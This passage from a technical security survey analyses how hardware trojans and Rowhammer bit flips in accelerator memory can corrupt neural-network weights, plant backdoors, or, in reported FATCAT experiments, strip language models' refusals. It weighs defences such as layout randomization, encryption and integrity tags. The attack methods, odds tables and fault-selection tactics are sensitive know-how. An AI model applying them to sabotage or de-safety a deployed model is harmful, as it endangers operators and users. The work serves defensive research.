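The accelerator needs some record of the randomized order. A table for 500 million blocks, with a 29-bit entry for each, would take 1.8 gigabytes, far more than the compute die can hold. If the accelerator moved whole 8-kilobyte rows instead, the table would shrink to about 2.4 megabytes and could stay on the die. A table in DRAM needs its own protection. *Deep TROJ* (2024) describes an attack that flips a bit in a page table, which an ordinary computer uses to find its data. The flip makes the computer read one block of weights in place of another, so an attacker who can edit such a table doesn't have to find the weight.

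A cipher can randomize the layout without a table. *Randomized Line-to-Row Mapping for Low-Overhead Rowhammer Mitigations* (Saxena, Mathur and Qureshi, 2023) proposes Rubix, in which the memory controller encrypts each requested address with a secret key drawn at boot. No two addresses encrypt to the same one, so the result is a permutation of the whole memory, and the static version needs just 16 bytes of storage. Saxena and colleagues designed Rubix to reduce the overhead of existing Rowhammer defences, so hiding weights would be a side benefit. It spreads heavily used data over many rows, so that ordinary programs rarely activate one row often enough to trigger those defences.

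Scattering data slows memory access. An 8-kilobyte row holds 128 lines of 64 bytes, and an accelerator that reads them in order opens the row once. If every line were placed at random, the accelerator would open a row for almost every line. Rubix therefore keeps groups of up to four neighbouring lines together, which cuts the 128 row openings to 32. Saxena and colleagues report slowdowns of 1% to 3% when they combine Rubix with three existing Rowhammer defences, but they simulated general-purpose programs. An accelerator running a language model reads gigabytes of weights in order and would probably slow down more.

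A second version, Rubix-D, changes the layout continuously while the machine runs. It XORs part of the address with a random key instead of encrypting it, and gradually moves data from the old key's layout to the new one's. XOR hides the layout from a trojan only weakly, because anyone who learns a single block's original and remapped addresses can XOR them to get the key, and with it the position of every other block that uses the same key.

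Scrambling without a key hides even less. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (2024) describes how some memory modules already rearrange their rows internally by XORing several address bits together. Researchers have been able to work out where each row is because the rearrangement stays within groups of eight rows and follows the same rule in every bank, and a trojan's designer in the memory factory would already know that rule.

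The key or table has to stay in trusted hardware, and the accelerator has to translate each address before the request reaches untrusted hardware. Rubix defends against a malicious program, so it can put its cipher in the memory controller. A trojan in the controller, however, could read each address both before and after translation. To defend against that trojan, the accelerator would have to translate addresses before they reach the controller, on the compute die next to the cipher engine that encrypts the data.

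A secret layout would also hinder some triggers. The DRAM trojan by Nagarajan and colleagues taps the wordline (the wire that opens a row) of one preselected address and fires after repeated accesses to that address. Under a secret permutation, the attacker can't tell which of their program's addresses, if any, maps to the tapped row, although ordinary traffic might still set off the trojan by accident.

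### Moving rows while the model runs

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *DNN-Defender*, protect a model by repeatedly moving the rows that hold its most sensitive weights. They find these rows by running the attacker's own bit search on a copy of the model, several times over, skipping the bits already found. The memory then swaps each sensitive row with a random one in four steps:

1. It copies a randomly chosen row into a reserved row.
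2. It copies the sensitive row into the place of the random row.
3. It copies the random row from the reserved row into the sensitive row's old place.
4. It copies a less important row into the reserved row, where it serves as the random row for the next swap.

The DRAM does all the copying internally, without sending data over the bus, and takes about 90 nanoseconds per row. Consecutive swaps share a step, so each swap takes three copies, or about 270 nanoseconds.

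In simulation, the attack cut the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-20, a small image classifier, from 91.71% to 10.90% with 20 bit flips. With DNN-Defender protecting the bits under attack, accuracy was still 91.71% after 1,150 attempted flips. With an older scheme that moves the hammered rows instead of the victim rows, accuracy fell to 75.65% after 342 attempted flips. Zhou and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 1,180 days to break their defence on memory whose bits flip after 4,000 row activations.

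These results don't show that moving the rows hides them. Zhou and colleagues tested only Rowhammer attackers, and they assume the attacker tracks each sensitive row to its new location and hammers there. The defence still works because copying a row restores the charge in its cells, so the attacker has to start over. A memory trojan doesn't drain charge, so restoring it doesn't stop the trojan. The swaps wouldn't be secret either, because the trojan's host chip carries them out, and an interposer on the command wires would pass along the row addresses for every copy. Row swapping could hide weights from a trojan only if the accelerator read each row onto the die, re-encrypted it, and wrote it back somewhere else, which would use the bus and take much longer than 270 nanoseconds.

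### Changing the model's own layout

Software can move the weights without any new hardware. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, insert meaningless parts into the network each time it loads, so that everything after them shifts to a different offset. Some insertions are dummy layers. If W is a layer's weights, X its input and φ its activation function, the dummy layer L is an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged:

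φ(φ(X · W) · L) = φ(X · W)

The equation holds for ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once. It does not hold for the smoother functions used in many language models. Other insertions are dummy neurons, whose weights and biases are all zero. They contribute nothing to the next layer in any model.

The software first ranks the weights by gradient to find the most sensitive ones. It puts a random number of insertions before these weights and scatters others through the rest of the model. It then repeats the search and starts over if any sensitive bit has landed on an address that previously held another sensitive bit. The process takes a few seconds, so Yan and colleagues suggest repeating it about every ten minutes.

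ObfusBFA tests its defence by choosing bits on the original model and flipping the same addresses in the altered one. Ten flips reduced an unprotected ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.84% to 0.10%, while the protected model's accuracy stayed at 75.85%. The results for planted misbehaviour were nearly as good. An attack that forces chosen misclassifications succeeded 99.67% of the time on an unprotected ResNet-32 and 21.4% of the time on a protected one, the worst result among fifteen combinations of attack and model. The defence increased ResNet-20's running time by 6.6%.

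Yan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and flips every bit within a set distance of each listed address, up to 11 positions either way. ResNet-32 lost about nine percentage points of accuracy at most, and most other models lost less. But this attacker covers only small shifts, and the layout may have moved much further, so the test gives little evidence of how the defence would fare against someone who can narrow down the shift.

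A trojan might be able to locate the chosen weights despite ObfusBFA's dummy neurons. Inserting neurons shifts the weights but, unlike a permutation, keeps them in their original order. If each layer could receive 0 to 63 dummy neurons, for example, an attacker who had found the start of a layer would have at most 64 arrangements of that layer to try. In unencrypted memory, the dummy neurons would also appear as long runs of zeros, which are easy to spot. ObfusBFA was designed to stop an unprivileged program that flips bits without reading the altered model, and Yan and colleagues never tested it against a trojan on the memory path.

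### The odds of a blind guess

Suppose the layout is a perfectly random permutation, the memory is encrypted, and the trojan gets no hint from the traffic. The 8 gigabytes of weights make up 5 × 10^8 blocks of 16 bytes. A blind guess finds one chosen block with a probability of 1 in 5 × 10^8, or 2 × 10^−9. To find all 13, the trojan has to match each flip with its own block, and the chance is

(1 / (5 × 10^8))^13 ≈ 8 × 10^−114

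If every flip happened to be at the same position within its block, it wouldn't matter which guess went with which target. The chance would then rise by a factor of 13! (about 6 billion) to 5 × 10^−104, which is still far too small for guessing to work.

The trojan has better odds when the units are larger or when the shuffle keeps each layer's weights together. The table assumes 32 layers of equal size and 13 targets, each in a different unit.

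| What the accelerator shuffles | Possible places | Chance of finding one target | Chance of finding all 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-byte blocks across the model | 500 million | 2 × 10^−9 | 8 × 10^−114 |
| 256-byte groups across the model, as in Rubix | 31 million | 3 × 10^−8 | 4 × 10^−98 |
| 16-byte blocks within each layer | 16 million | 6 × 10^−8 | 3 × 10^−94 |
| 8-kilobyte rows across the model | 977,000 | 1 × 10^−6 | 1 × 10^−78 |
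| 8-kilobyte rows within each layer | 30,500 | 3 × 10^−5 | 5 × 10^−59 |

The apparent safety of every option in the last column depends heavily on the number 13. Li, Meng and colleagues report in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that a single flipped bit can be enough to plant a backdoor, and other attacks ruin a language model with one flipped bit. The middle column applies to those attacks, and with 8-kilobyte rows it gives the trojan a one-in-a-million chance per guess. Targets that share a row also count as a single target.

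Repeated guessing works better against a fixed layout than against one that keeps changing. If an accomplice could test one block per second by querying the model, finding a particular block among 500 million would take about eight years on average. Reshuffling between guesses would only double that time. The difference is much larger with 13 targets. If the layout is fixed and single flips have a visible effect, the attacker can find the blocks one at a time, but if the layout keeps changing, all 13 guesses have to be right at once.

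A trojan can also avoid guessing by flipping the same bit position in every row. If the accelerator shuffles only whole rows, each target keeps its offset inside its row, so 977,000 flips, one per row, are certain to hit any given target. The other 976,999 hit weights the attacker did not choose. This would spoil a backdoor, which depends on the model otherwise working normally, but might suit an attacker who only wants to wreck the model. Rowhammer can't flip that many bits, but a circuit on the bus could do it in one pass through the weights.

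### Relearning the layout

A layout that the accelerator chooses once, at boot or load time, stays secret only if the attacker cannot test it. Yao and colleagues encountered a similar one-time scramble with DeepHammer, their Rowhammer attack. Memory controllers encode data with a random seed set at boot before sending it to the DRAM, to make the signals on the bus less regular. After a reboot, cells that used to flip from 1 to 0 sometimes flipped from 0 to 1, and the attack failed because it needs exact flips.

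Yao and colleagues found that the new seed had changed the direction of the flips but not the location of the vulnerable cells, so they didn't need to repeat the full survey of the memory, which can take a few hours. They discarded every page with no vulnerable bit at an offset they wanted, which removed the great majority, and retested the direction of the flips in the rest.

A secret permutation would be harder to relearn because it changes where the weights are stored. The attacker in DeepHammer could easily run a test by hammering some of its own memory and looking at the result. A trojan that alters an encrypted block can't see the result and would need an accomplice to query the model. However, the trojan handles every read request, and the order of the requests may reveal the weights' positions without any test.

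The shuffle can also leak the layout it produces. Software usually shuffles with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which works backwards through a list and swaps each item i with an item j at or before position i. It computes j as r mod (i + 1), where r is a random number. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work had shown that the division in this step affects the chip's power use enough to reveal j. An attacker who recovers every j can undo every swap.

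Puškáč and colleagues replace the division with a method that uses only addition, comparison and subtraction, and multiply r by a secret number that a later step cancels. They tested the protected shuffle on a microcontroller running a network of 19 neurons, where shuffling hides the order of the multiplications from someone measuring power to steal the weights. A few hundred measurements were enough to recover a weight without shuffling, but 50,000 measurements of the protected shuffle revealed only the weight's sign. The protected shuffle took 4% longer than the ordinary one for layers of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for layers of 1,000.

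That experiment used a power probe and concerned the order of computation, but a trojan on the memory bus can exploit a closely related weakness in memory layout. If the accelerator shuffles blocks that are already in DRAM, each swap reads and writes two addresses, and the trojan can record the whole permutation as the accelerator creates it. A keyed cipher avoids this because the accelerator can compute each block's final address on the die and write the block there once.

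### When many weights will do

Many attackers, unlike those considered so far, don't need particular weights. If thousands of different weights would serve equally well, hiding any one of them is of little use. Yao and colleagues' search could generate many distinct sets of bits that would each ruin a model if flipped. The experiments with DNN-Defender also support this point. When an attacker skipped the protected bits and searched for others, Zhou and colleagues had to protect about 24,000 bits of VGG-11, another image classifier, before the attack became no better than random flips.

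Nobody has counted the bits useful to an attacker in a model with 8 billion weights. If altering any one of 24,000 blocks were enough, a blind guess would succeed 1 time in 21,000, and altering about 14,000 blocks would give the trojan an even chance of hitting at least one of them. A single pass through the weights takes 125 million read requests, so a trojan could easily make 14,000 alterations.

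Attackers also need to know less about the model than the early experiments assumed. *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attack that plants a backdoor by replacing part of the network and requires knowledge of only the architecture. *Tossing in the Dark* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents Groan, an attack on models in which a public encoder extracts features from an image and a private decoder turns them into an answer. Groan works without access to the decoder. The attacker queries the complete model, trains a substitute decoder on the answers, and uses the substitute to choose which bits to flip in the encoder. Random queries produced a poor substitute, so Groan concentrates on inputs near the substitute's boundary between two answers, where its output is uncertain. It then alternates between improving the image patch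 that activates the backdoor and choosing the next bit to flip.

With 48 bit flips on average, Groan made the model give the attacker's answer on 89.9% of images with the patch, while ordinary accuracy fell by 3.1%. Groan still requires the encoder's exact weights, a small set of suitable images, and permission to query the model. It also requires exact positions, because Wang and colleagues choose each bit individually and then arrange for the right page of the encoder to be stored in vulnerable memory. A secret layout would therefore hamper Groan about as much as it would hamper an attack with full knowledge of the model.

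CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, is a greater threat to layout randomization because it can use a flip anywhere in the small high-precision arrays of a quantized model. They ran it on a real server against address space layout randomization, a standard operating system feature that changes where a program's data is placed each time it starts. The attacker loads a dummy model of the same shape, with random weights, and records when the memory for the important arrays is allocated. Over 40 runs, the pages holding ResNet-18's biases appeared in 79 positions, all within a range of 262.

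The attacker puts vulnerable pages in the 32 most likely positions and hammers all of them, without finding out which position is right. This reduced the accuracy of nine of ten models to no more than 0.3 percentage points above guessing, and the tenth, ResNet-50, fell from 96.1% to 13.4%. Retraining the model, which makes an old list of target bits useless, gave only partial protection. The attack still reduced four of six image classifiers to guessing in every run during another 50 rounds of training, which changed up to 40% of their 8-bit weights.

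| Attack | What it must know about the weights | What it must know about their location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepHammer, Yao and colleagues | All of them | The exact position of each chosen bit |
| Groan, Wang and colleagues | Those of the public encoder | The exact position of each chosen bit in the encoder |
| CoarseHammer, Abumandour and colleagues | None, only the shapes and number formats of the arrays | The pages likely to hold the small arrays |

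Abumandour and colleagues argue that ObfusBFA wouldn't stop CoarseHammer, because the defense changes offsets that the attack doesn't use. They didn't test the two against each other, but the argument holds where the defense shifts a small array by a few neurons or shuffles weights only within the array, since both keep the array contiguous. If 4,096 normalization weights of two bytes each fill one 8-kilobyte row, shuffling them within the row doesn't protect them, because the attack works with a flip anywhere in that row.

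Permuting the whole memory, by contrast, scatters the small arrays among the quantized weights. Those arrays hold less than 0.04% of the bits in the four language models that Abumandour and colleagues tested, so a blind flip would rarely hit one. Their random baseline approximates such an attack by spreading flips evenly over all the parameters. In it, up to 64 flips reduced the language models to guessing in at most 12.5% of runs. If each further batch of 64 carried the same risk, about 330 flips would give an even chance of ruining the most fragile model. A trojan could easily make that many flips, though they would be hard to produce with Rowhammer.

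The small arrays may not need hiding. In the running example, they make up 0.04% of the model, or about 3 megabytes, which would fit in the on-chip memory of a data-centre GPU. If an accelerator loaded these arrays once, checked them, and kept them on the chip, a memory trojan could no longer reach them. However, some formats store a separate scale for each small group of weights, and those scales would take up far more space.

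### With and without integrity tags

When every block has a sound integrity tag and the accelerator stops at the first failure, a secret layout adds almost nothing to the protection against chosen changes, because the tag exposes a flipped bit wherever it lands. An attacker who had to guess both a 64-bit tag and the location of one block would have about a 1 in 10^28 chance of success, compared with 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 for the tag alone. That difference hardly justifies the extra row openings.

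Without tags, the value of a secret layout depends on the encryption mode. In XTS mode, an attacker can't choose the new values but can choose which block to scramble, and scrambling normalization weights does more harm than scrambling ordinary ones. Permuting the whole memory removes that choice. In counter mode, the permutation does more, because nothing else prevents an attacker from flipping chosen bits. GuardNN's prototype, which uses counter mode and has no tags, would gain the most from a secret layout. It would be well protected against a backdoor that needs several exact flips as long as the layout stayed secret, but a trojan could still ruin the model by flipping a few hundred bits at random.

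## Whether random corruption is harmless when nothing checks integrity

Several products encrypt memory without integrity tags. Lee and colleagues report that the current version of Intel's SGX does so in XTS mode. *Obelix* (2025) reports that AMD's SEV, which encrypts virtual machines, also relies on encryption alone to prevent targeted changes. If a trojan alters a ciphertext block in XTS-encrypted memory, the accelerator computes with a block of random weights without detecting the change. One view is that this gives the attacker nothing, because the attacker can't control the random values. The opposing view is that random weights can still change the model's behavior, and that nobody will notice.

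### The hope that damage will show itself

*Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (Buhren, Gueron and colleagues, 2016) sets out the case for relying on encryption alone. An attacker who alters encrypted memory doesn't know what data they are changing and can't control what it turns into. If that were enough protection, designers could leave out integrity tags, which Buhren and colleagues estimate take up more than 20% of the memory.

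Disk encryption has long relied on a similar hope, which Niels Ferguson of Microsoft called "poor-man's authentication" in a 2006 paper quoted on ritter.vg. Any change to the ciphertext garbles the plaintext, and a program that reads garbage will probably crash. But when the US standards institute, NIST (2010), approved the XTS mode for storage devices, it stated that XTS does not authenticate data.

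Without an integrity check, random corruption is often noticed in encrypted program code, but in encrypted weights it can change the results unnoticed. In *Evaluating Data Encryption Effects on the Resilience of an Artificial Neural Network*, Cantoro, Deligiannis and colleagues (2020) report that in their earlier work on code, encryption alone exposed 81.5% to 93.5% of single-bit faults, because garbled bytes often aren't valid instructions. They then encrypted the 283 weights of a small classifier and flipped bits in the ciphertext. Without encryption, 24% of flips changed the results unnoticed. With three encryption modes that spread an error across a block, 93% to 98% of flips did, and the software noticed fewer than 1%. Almost any bit pattern is a valid weight, so the only symptom the software could catch was NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result).

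Cantoro and colleagues didn't test XTS, but it spreads an error across a block in the same way. One of their three modes, PCBC, also carries an error forward into every later block. In that mode, software that checked the known padding bytes at the end of the data caught 99.4% of the faults. XTS confines the damage to 16 bytes, so the padding would stay intact unless the trojan altered the last block.

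An attacker can also profit from damage they don't control. Buhren and colleagues demonstrated this on GnuPG, an encryption program, running under a software imitation of AMD's memory encryption. GnuPG's RSA keys are built on two secret primes, p and q, whose product n is public. The program computes a signature in two halves, one for each prime, and combines them. The researchers corrupted the encrypted copy of one prime so that only the half for p came out wrong. The faulty signature s′ then differs from the correct one, s, by a multiple of q that is not a multiple of p, and a greatest common divisor reveals the key:

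q = gcd(s′ − s, n)

The attack worked with any wrong value of the corrupted prime, but it required GnuPG's check of its own signatures to be off, which is not the default. *From random block corruption to privilege escalation* (Kurmus, Ioannou and colleagues, 2017) makes a related case for file systems. Random corruption is therefore dangerous to a neural network if an attacker wants a change that almost any wrong value will cause.

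### Errors in ciphertext and errors in plaintext

Server memory usually has error-correcting codes, but *MILR* (Ponader, Kundu and Solihin, 2020) explains why they don't help much once the data has been decrypted. A common code adds 7 check bits to each 32-bit word, enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. It is designed for errors that are scattered at random, with rarely more than one in a word. Accidental errors in stored ciphertext generally fit this pattern, so the code can repair most of them before decryption.

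If one wrong ciphertext bit gets past the error-correcting code, XTS decryption turns it into about 64 wrong bits within a single 128-bit block. With 32-bit weights, the block holds four neighbouring weights, each with about 16 wrong bits. The chance that a given weight has at most one wrong bit, and is therefore repairable, is 33 in 2^32, or about 1 in 130 million. A trojan can ensure that its change gets past the code by computing matching check bits, which requires no secret key.

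The same code could still detect the damage if the accelerator computed the check bits from the plaintext, before encryption. A random 32-bit word matches its 7 check bits 1 time in 128 and looks like a correctable error 39 times in 128. In the other 88 cases, the code reports an error it can't correct. In a block of four words, at least one would trigger such a report 99% of the time. This is a weak substitute for an integrity tag, but it adds no overhead beyond ordinary error correction.

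MILR itself repairs weights by using the network's own arithmetic. A layer computes its output from its input and its weights, so software that has a correct input and output can solve for the weights. For a fully connected layer with input A, weights B and output C, where A is a square matrix with an inverse:

A · B = C, so B = A⁻¹ · C

The software keeps correct inputs and outputs, called checkpoints, on a disk or in other reliable storage. At intervals it runs each layer on a pseudorandom input and compares a few of the outputs with stored values. If they differ, it solves the equations for the correct weights and overwrites the damaged ones. Full repair is possible only if at most one layer between two checkpoints is damaged.

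Ponader and colleagues tested this in 2020 on three small image classifiers with 0.7 to 2.4 million 32-bit weights. To imitate the effect of decryption, they inverted all 32 bits of randomly chosen weights. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, MILR restored 99.9% of the original accuracy with up to 1 weight in 2,000 damaged. They also replaced whole layers with random values. Replacing either fully connected layer in the digit network cut accuracy to about 10% of its original level, and MILR restored it completely. Convolution layers were harder to restore because MILR stores too few equations to solve for all their weights at once. It couldn't rebuild two of the three in the digit network, six of the seven in the second network, or any of the six in the third.

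A test with scattered bit flips compared MILR more directly with ordinary error correction. With 1 bit in 2,000 flipped, the second network kept 16.9% of its accuracy with ordinary error correction alone, 80.2% with MILR alone and 100% with both.

These results apply less to trojans than to accidental errors. Inverting every bit is milder than random decryption, since it turns a weight of 0.05 into about −90, while a random 32-bit pattern can be as large as 10^38. MILR also needs 54% as much storage as a spare copy of the model for the second network, 89% as much for the third, and slightly more than a full copy for the digit network (6.81 megabytes against 6.68). It checks for errors that stay in memory, but a trojan on the bus can corrupt one read and return the next one intact, so a periodic check would catch it only if the trojan was active during the check.

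Software that hashes each layer has the same gap. *Work in Progress* (Santriaji, Algary and colleagues, 2023) reports that layer hashes detected every change and cannot be evaded. That is true for changes to the stored weights, but for a trojan that alters data in transit, it is true only if the accelerator hashes the same copy it computes with.

Another approach is to scatter the damage so that a code can repair it. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) protects the top four bits of sensitive weights with a stronger code, which corrects up to 12 wrong bits in each group of 12 weights in the paper's language-model tests. If a group held neighbouring weights and one XTS error scrambled them all, about 24 of the protected bits would be wrong, twice the limit. *SANAI* therefore uses a secret key to put neighbouring weights in different groups. A scrambled block of sixteen 8-bit weights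 would then usually add one bad weight, with at most four wrong protected bits, to each group it touches.

Rahaman and colleagues tested bit flips in unencrypted weights, so extending their result to XTS is an inference. The code also tolerates errors in only about 9.4% of its bits. Half the bits in a scrambled block are wrong, so a trojan that scrambled about a fifth of all blocks would exceed that limit.

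### What a random weight looks like in each number format

Trained weights are mostly much smaller than 1. How far a random replacement departs from that depends on the number format.

An 8-bit integer always lies between −128 and 127, and a random one has an average magnitude of 64. The layer's scale multiplies a scrambled weight as usual, so scrambling can't make a weight larger than the format already allows. Sixteen scrambled weights among 8 billion will seldom matter. Rakin and colleagues' finding that 100 random bit flips barely affected an 8-bit ResNet-18 is consistent with this, but it understates the damage in XTS memory, where 100 flips in separate blocks would scramble 1,600 weights and leave about 6,400 bits wrong.

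Bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, is very different. It has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits e and seven fraction bits f. For e from 1 to 254, the value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128)

In a random pattern, all 256 values of e are equally likely. The 128 values from 127 to 254 give a magnitude of 1 or more, so half of all patterns are at least that large. The last value, 255, stands for infinity or NaN and turns up 1 time in 256. A 16-byte block holds eight bfloat16 weights, which gives these chances for a scrambled block:

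- At least one finite weight of magnitude 1 or more: 1 − (1/2)^8 = 99.6%
- At least one infinity or NaN: 1 − (255/256)^8 = 3.1%

The large values are often enormous. The largest of the eight typically has a magnitude of about 10^32.

| Format | Weights in 16 bytes | Largest finite magnitude | Chance that a random block contains an infinity or NaN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit integer | 16 | 128 × scale | 0 |
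| FP8 (8-bit floating point, E4M3 version) | 16 | 448 × scale | 11.8% |
| FP16 (16-bit floating point) | 8 | 65,504 | 22.4% |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.1% |
| 32-bit floating point | 4 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.6% |

With floating-point weights, XTS can therefore make the attack easier. Lin and colleagues ruined classifiers by flipping the top exponent bit of one 16-bit weight. Santriaji and colleagues, who studied counter mode, also found that bit the most harmful in a small network with 32-bit weights, where a single flip cut accuracy from 98% to 16.5% in the worst case. In counter mode the attacker has to pick that bit, but in XTS mode any change to a block of eight 16-bit weights has a 99.6% chance of setting the top exponent bit of at least one of them.

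*FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) simulated random 16-byte blocks in nine formats on two open-weight language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with about a billion weights. The results fit the arithmetic well. With 8-bit integers, none of 5,880 random blocks reduced the output to gibberish. With FP8, 11.8% of the blocks did so on Llama and 11.2% on Gemma, almost exactly the predicted frequency of NaN. With bfloat16, the figures were 16.9% and 5.2%, higher than the 3.1% predicted for infinities and NaN, because very large finite weights also do harm.

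Horvath and colleagues also counted how often a random block made the models give at least ten more harmful answers to 100 harmful requests. In bfloat16, 3% of blocks did this on Llama and 13% to 14% on Gemma. With 8-bit integers, none of the 200 blocks sampled per model did.

Quantized formats are most vulnerable in their scales, because one wrong scale changes every weight it multiplies. In every format but one, 23% to 63% of simulated faults in a scale made Gemma less safe by the same measure. The exception was a format whose small-group scales are 8-bit numbers with a limited range. For Llama, the figure was 0% to 15%.

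A random fault rarely hits a scale in formats that have very few of them, but some formats have a great many. Q4_0, a popular 4-bit format, puts a 2-byte scale before every 16 bytes of weights, so 89% of aligned 16-byte blocks overlap a scale. The scales take up a ninth of the model, so a large model's scales wouldn't fit on the chip.

The wide range of bfloat16 does have the benefit of making scrambled weights easy to recognise. If all the real weights in a layer are smaller than 1, an accelerator that rejected anything larger would let through only (127/256)^8 of scrambled blocks, or about 1 in 270, and those blocks would contain only small weights. This check doesn't work for eight-bit integers, because every pattern is plausible, but it is also less necessary for them.

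### Random faults that reduced a model's refusals

Horvath and colleagues induced physical faults in two NVIDIA computers for robots and other edge devices. Both encrypt their memory in XTS mode by default and don't protect its integrity. The faults corrupted at least 16 aligned bytes at a time, as expected with XTS, and the computers often kept running normally.

Some of these faults weakened the models' safety training while leaving their output coherent. In the attacker's best case on Llama, refusals fell from 98 to between 23 and 35 out of 100 harmful requests, and the model's score on the MMLU exam dropped by about one percentage point. Between 32 and 38 of the answers contained specific, usable harmful content, and the other non-refusals were vague, evasive or garbled. On Gemma, refusals fell from 93 to 47, with 50 harmful answers and no loss on the exam. A language model graded the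 answers, and a second one gave somewhat different counts but the same overall pattern.

Random damage could have such a regular effect because many different wrong values lead to the same result. Gemma normalizes the output of each of its components, which means dividing it by the square root of its average squared value. If the output contains a number above about 1.8 × 10^19, its square is too large for the format and becomes infinity, and dividing by infinity gives zero. The component then contributes nothing, whatever the random value was. In 11 of 12 such cases, the damaged Gemma gave the same answer to at least 98 of 100 requests as a copy with that component removed in software. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can therefore predict what a random fault in a given place will do.

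This is the neural-network counterpart of the corrupted prime in GnuPG, and encryption may even have helped the attack. The effect depends on very large weights, and Horvath and colleagues point out that the same faults would produce fewer of them in unencrypted memory. They left open whether the attack would be harder there.

The effect also depends on the model's design. Llama doesn't normalize its components' outputs in this way, so the effect of a very large weight spreads through the rest of the network. When the physical faults corrupted Llama's bfloat16 weights during loading, they damaged the whole model every time. The drop in refusals occurred in an FP8 version, where the faults corrupted a scale.

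A third experiment used a robot-arm control model with FP16 weights. The control software stopped when the model's output contained NaN, a simple form of poor-man's authentication. In simulation, one random block in the weights used to plan the arm's movements triggered this check in 47% of cases, but in another 35% the model planned erratic movements that the check did not catch. Physical faults also made the real arm move abruptly.

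The evidence is limited because the language models were small, the attackers had physical access to an opened device, and no trojan was involved. Someone with their own copy of an open-weight model can remove its refusals far more easily by editing the weights, so the attack matters mainly where a model is locked inside a device or controls something physical. A trojan on the memory path would be more precise than a physical fault because it can alter exactly the block it selects, but it would still have to find out which block to target.

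### Choosing among random outcomes

Because XTS is deterministic, a trojan can also reproduce the same corruption until the key changes. An attacker who can see the effect could therefore try many alterations of a block, each with a random result, and keep the most useful one.

The number of tries depends on how much the attacker wants to control, as these averages for 8-bit weights show.

| What the attacker wants | Average number of tries |
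| --- | --- |
| One chosen value, with any damage to the fifteen neighbours | 256 |
| Two chosen values in the same block | 65,536 |
| 13 chosen values in 13 blocks, if each one's effect is visible separately | 3,328 |
| 13 chosen values in 13 blocks, if only the complete set has a visible effect | 2 × 10^31 |
| One chosen value, with every neighbour within 10 steps of its original value | 5 × 10^18 |

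These figures come from arithmetic, and no published trojan appears to work this way. They suggest that feedback gives an attacker coarse control of a few weights but no way to change them without damaging neighbouring weights. An attacker could ruin a model with a single flip, or make a change that works despite the damage. A backdoor that needs 84 exact flips, like the one Rakin and colleagues planted in ResNet-18, is practical only if each flip has a visible effect by itself and the model tolerates 84 scrambled blocks.

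The *FATCAT* simulations give an idea of what an attacker could gain by selecting among random blocks. For one target in the bfloat16 version of Llama, Horvath and colleagues tried 20 random blocks. The median block led to 11 harmful answers out of 100, hardly more than the 9 from the undamaged model, but the best block led to 42. Their attacker can't select the best block, as they note, but a trojan with feedback could.

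Their physical experiments do demonstrate a simpler kind of selection, in which the attacker repeats a request under fresh random faults until an answer is useful. On one of the devices, 40% of the harmful requests to Llama produced a harmful answer within 15 attempts, and 97% did within 50. Unlike in the search described above, the attacker keeps the answer and not the altered weights, but the results show that repeated tries can make up for a lack of control. In 2016, Buhren and colleagues proposed something closer to that search but didn't carry it out. It was a variant of their attack, meant for other signature schemes, that blindly tries to produce a certain bit pattern in a decrypted value.

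Getting feedback to the trojan would be the hard part, because an accomplice would have to judge the model's answers and somehow tell the trojan which alteration to keep. If each try took ten seconds, 256 tries would take about 43 minutes. An operator who reloaded the model under a new key every half hour would often interrupt the search, and any useful alteration the trojan had already found would stop working. The operator would have to reload from verified storage, because re-encrypting the weights already in memory could make the trojan's random values permanent.

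Larger cipher blocks would make selection even harder. A public comment published by NIST (2023) recommends replacing XTS with a cipher that typically works on 4,096 bytes at a time. One altered bit would then randomize 4,096 8-bit weights instead of 16, so an attacker would have little hope of getting a useful result with tolerable side effects. Wrecking the model would become easier, though, because each alteration would corrupt 256 times as many weights.

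All of this assumes that the trojan generates its altered ciphertext. Attackers can instead move valid ciphertext blocks to new addresses. *SEVurity* (2020) demonstrated this on AMD server processors, where it gave attackers control over the plaintext without random trials.

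## Whether a trojan can return old or misplaced ciphertext

A trojan that can't forge an integrity tag can still return data that the accelerator encrypted and tagged. In a replay, it returns an old block and its old tag at the address where the accelerator wrote them. In a relocation, it returns a block from a different address. In a rollback, an attacker restores an entire earlier model, either by replaying every block or by getting the operator's software to load an old file. None of these attacks requires the key, and when one succeeds, the accelerator computes with real weights instead of random ones.

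### Why an old block still passes its check

Suppose the operator overwrites the weights at address a, and the tag covers only the ciphertext and the address. The accelerator has then computed two tags for that address:

M_old = H_K(C_old, a)

M_new = H_K(C_new, a)

Including the address in the tag stops relocation but not replay. If the trojan returns C_old with M_old at address a, the accelerator computes H_K(C_old, a), gets M_old, and accepts the block, because the calculation doesn't depend on which block came later. If the trojan returns the same pair at address b, the accelerator computes H_K(C_old, b), which doesn't match M_old.

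A version number in the tag stops replay only if the trojan can't change it. Hua and colleagues point out that an attacker can restore the old data, tag and version number together. General-purpose processors have this problem because programs write to memory in no fixed order. The processor can't work out how many times it has written a given block, so it has to store each block's version number in DRAM. Intel's original SGX stores a 56-bit version number for every 64-byte block, which adds 11% to storage and memory traffic.

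A trojan in the memory chip may be able to return old data without saving a copy of it. If the trojan ignores a write command, the old block, tag and version number stay where they are. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) lists a software attack with the same effect, in which someone changes a memory module's settings so that writes don't persist.

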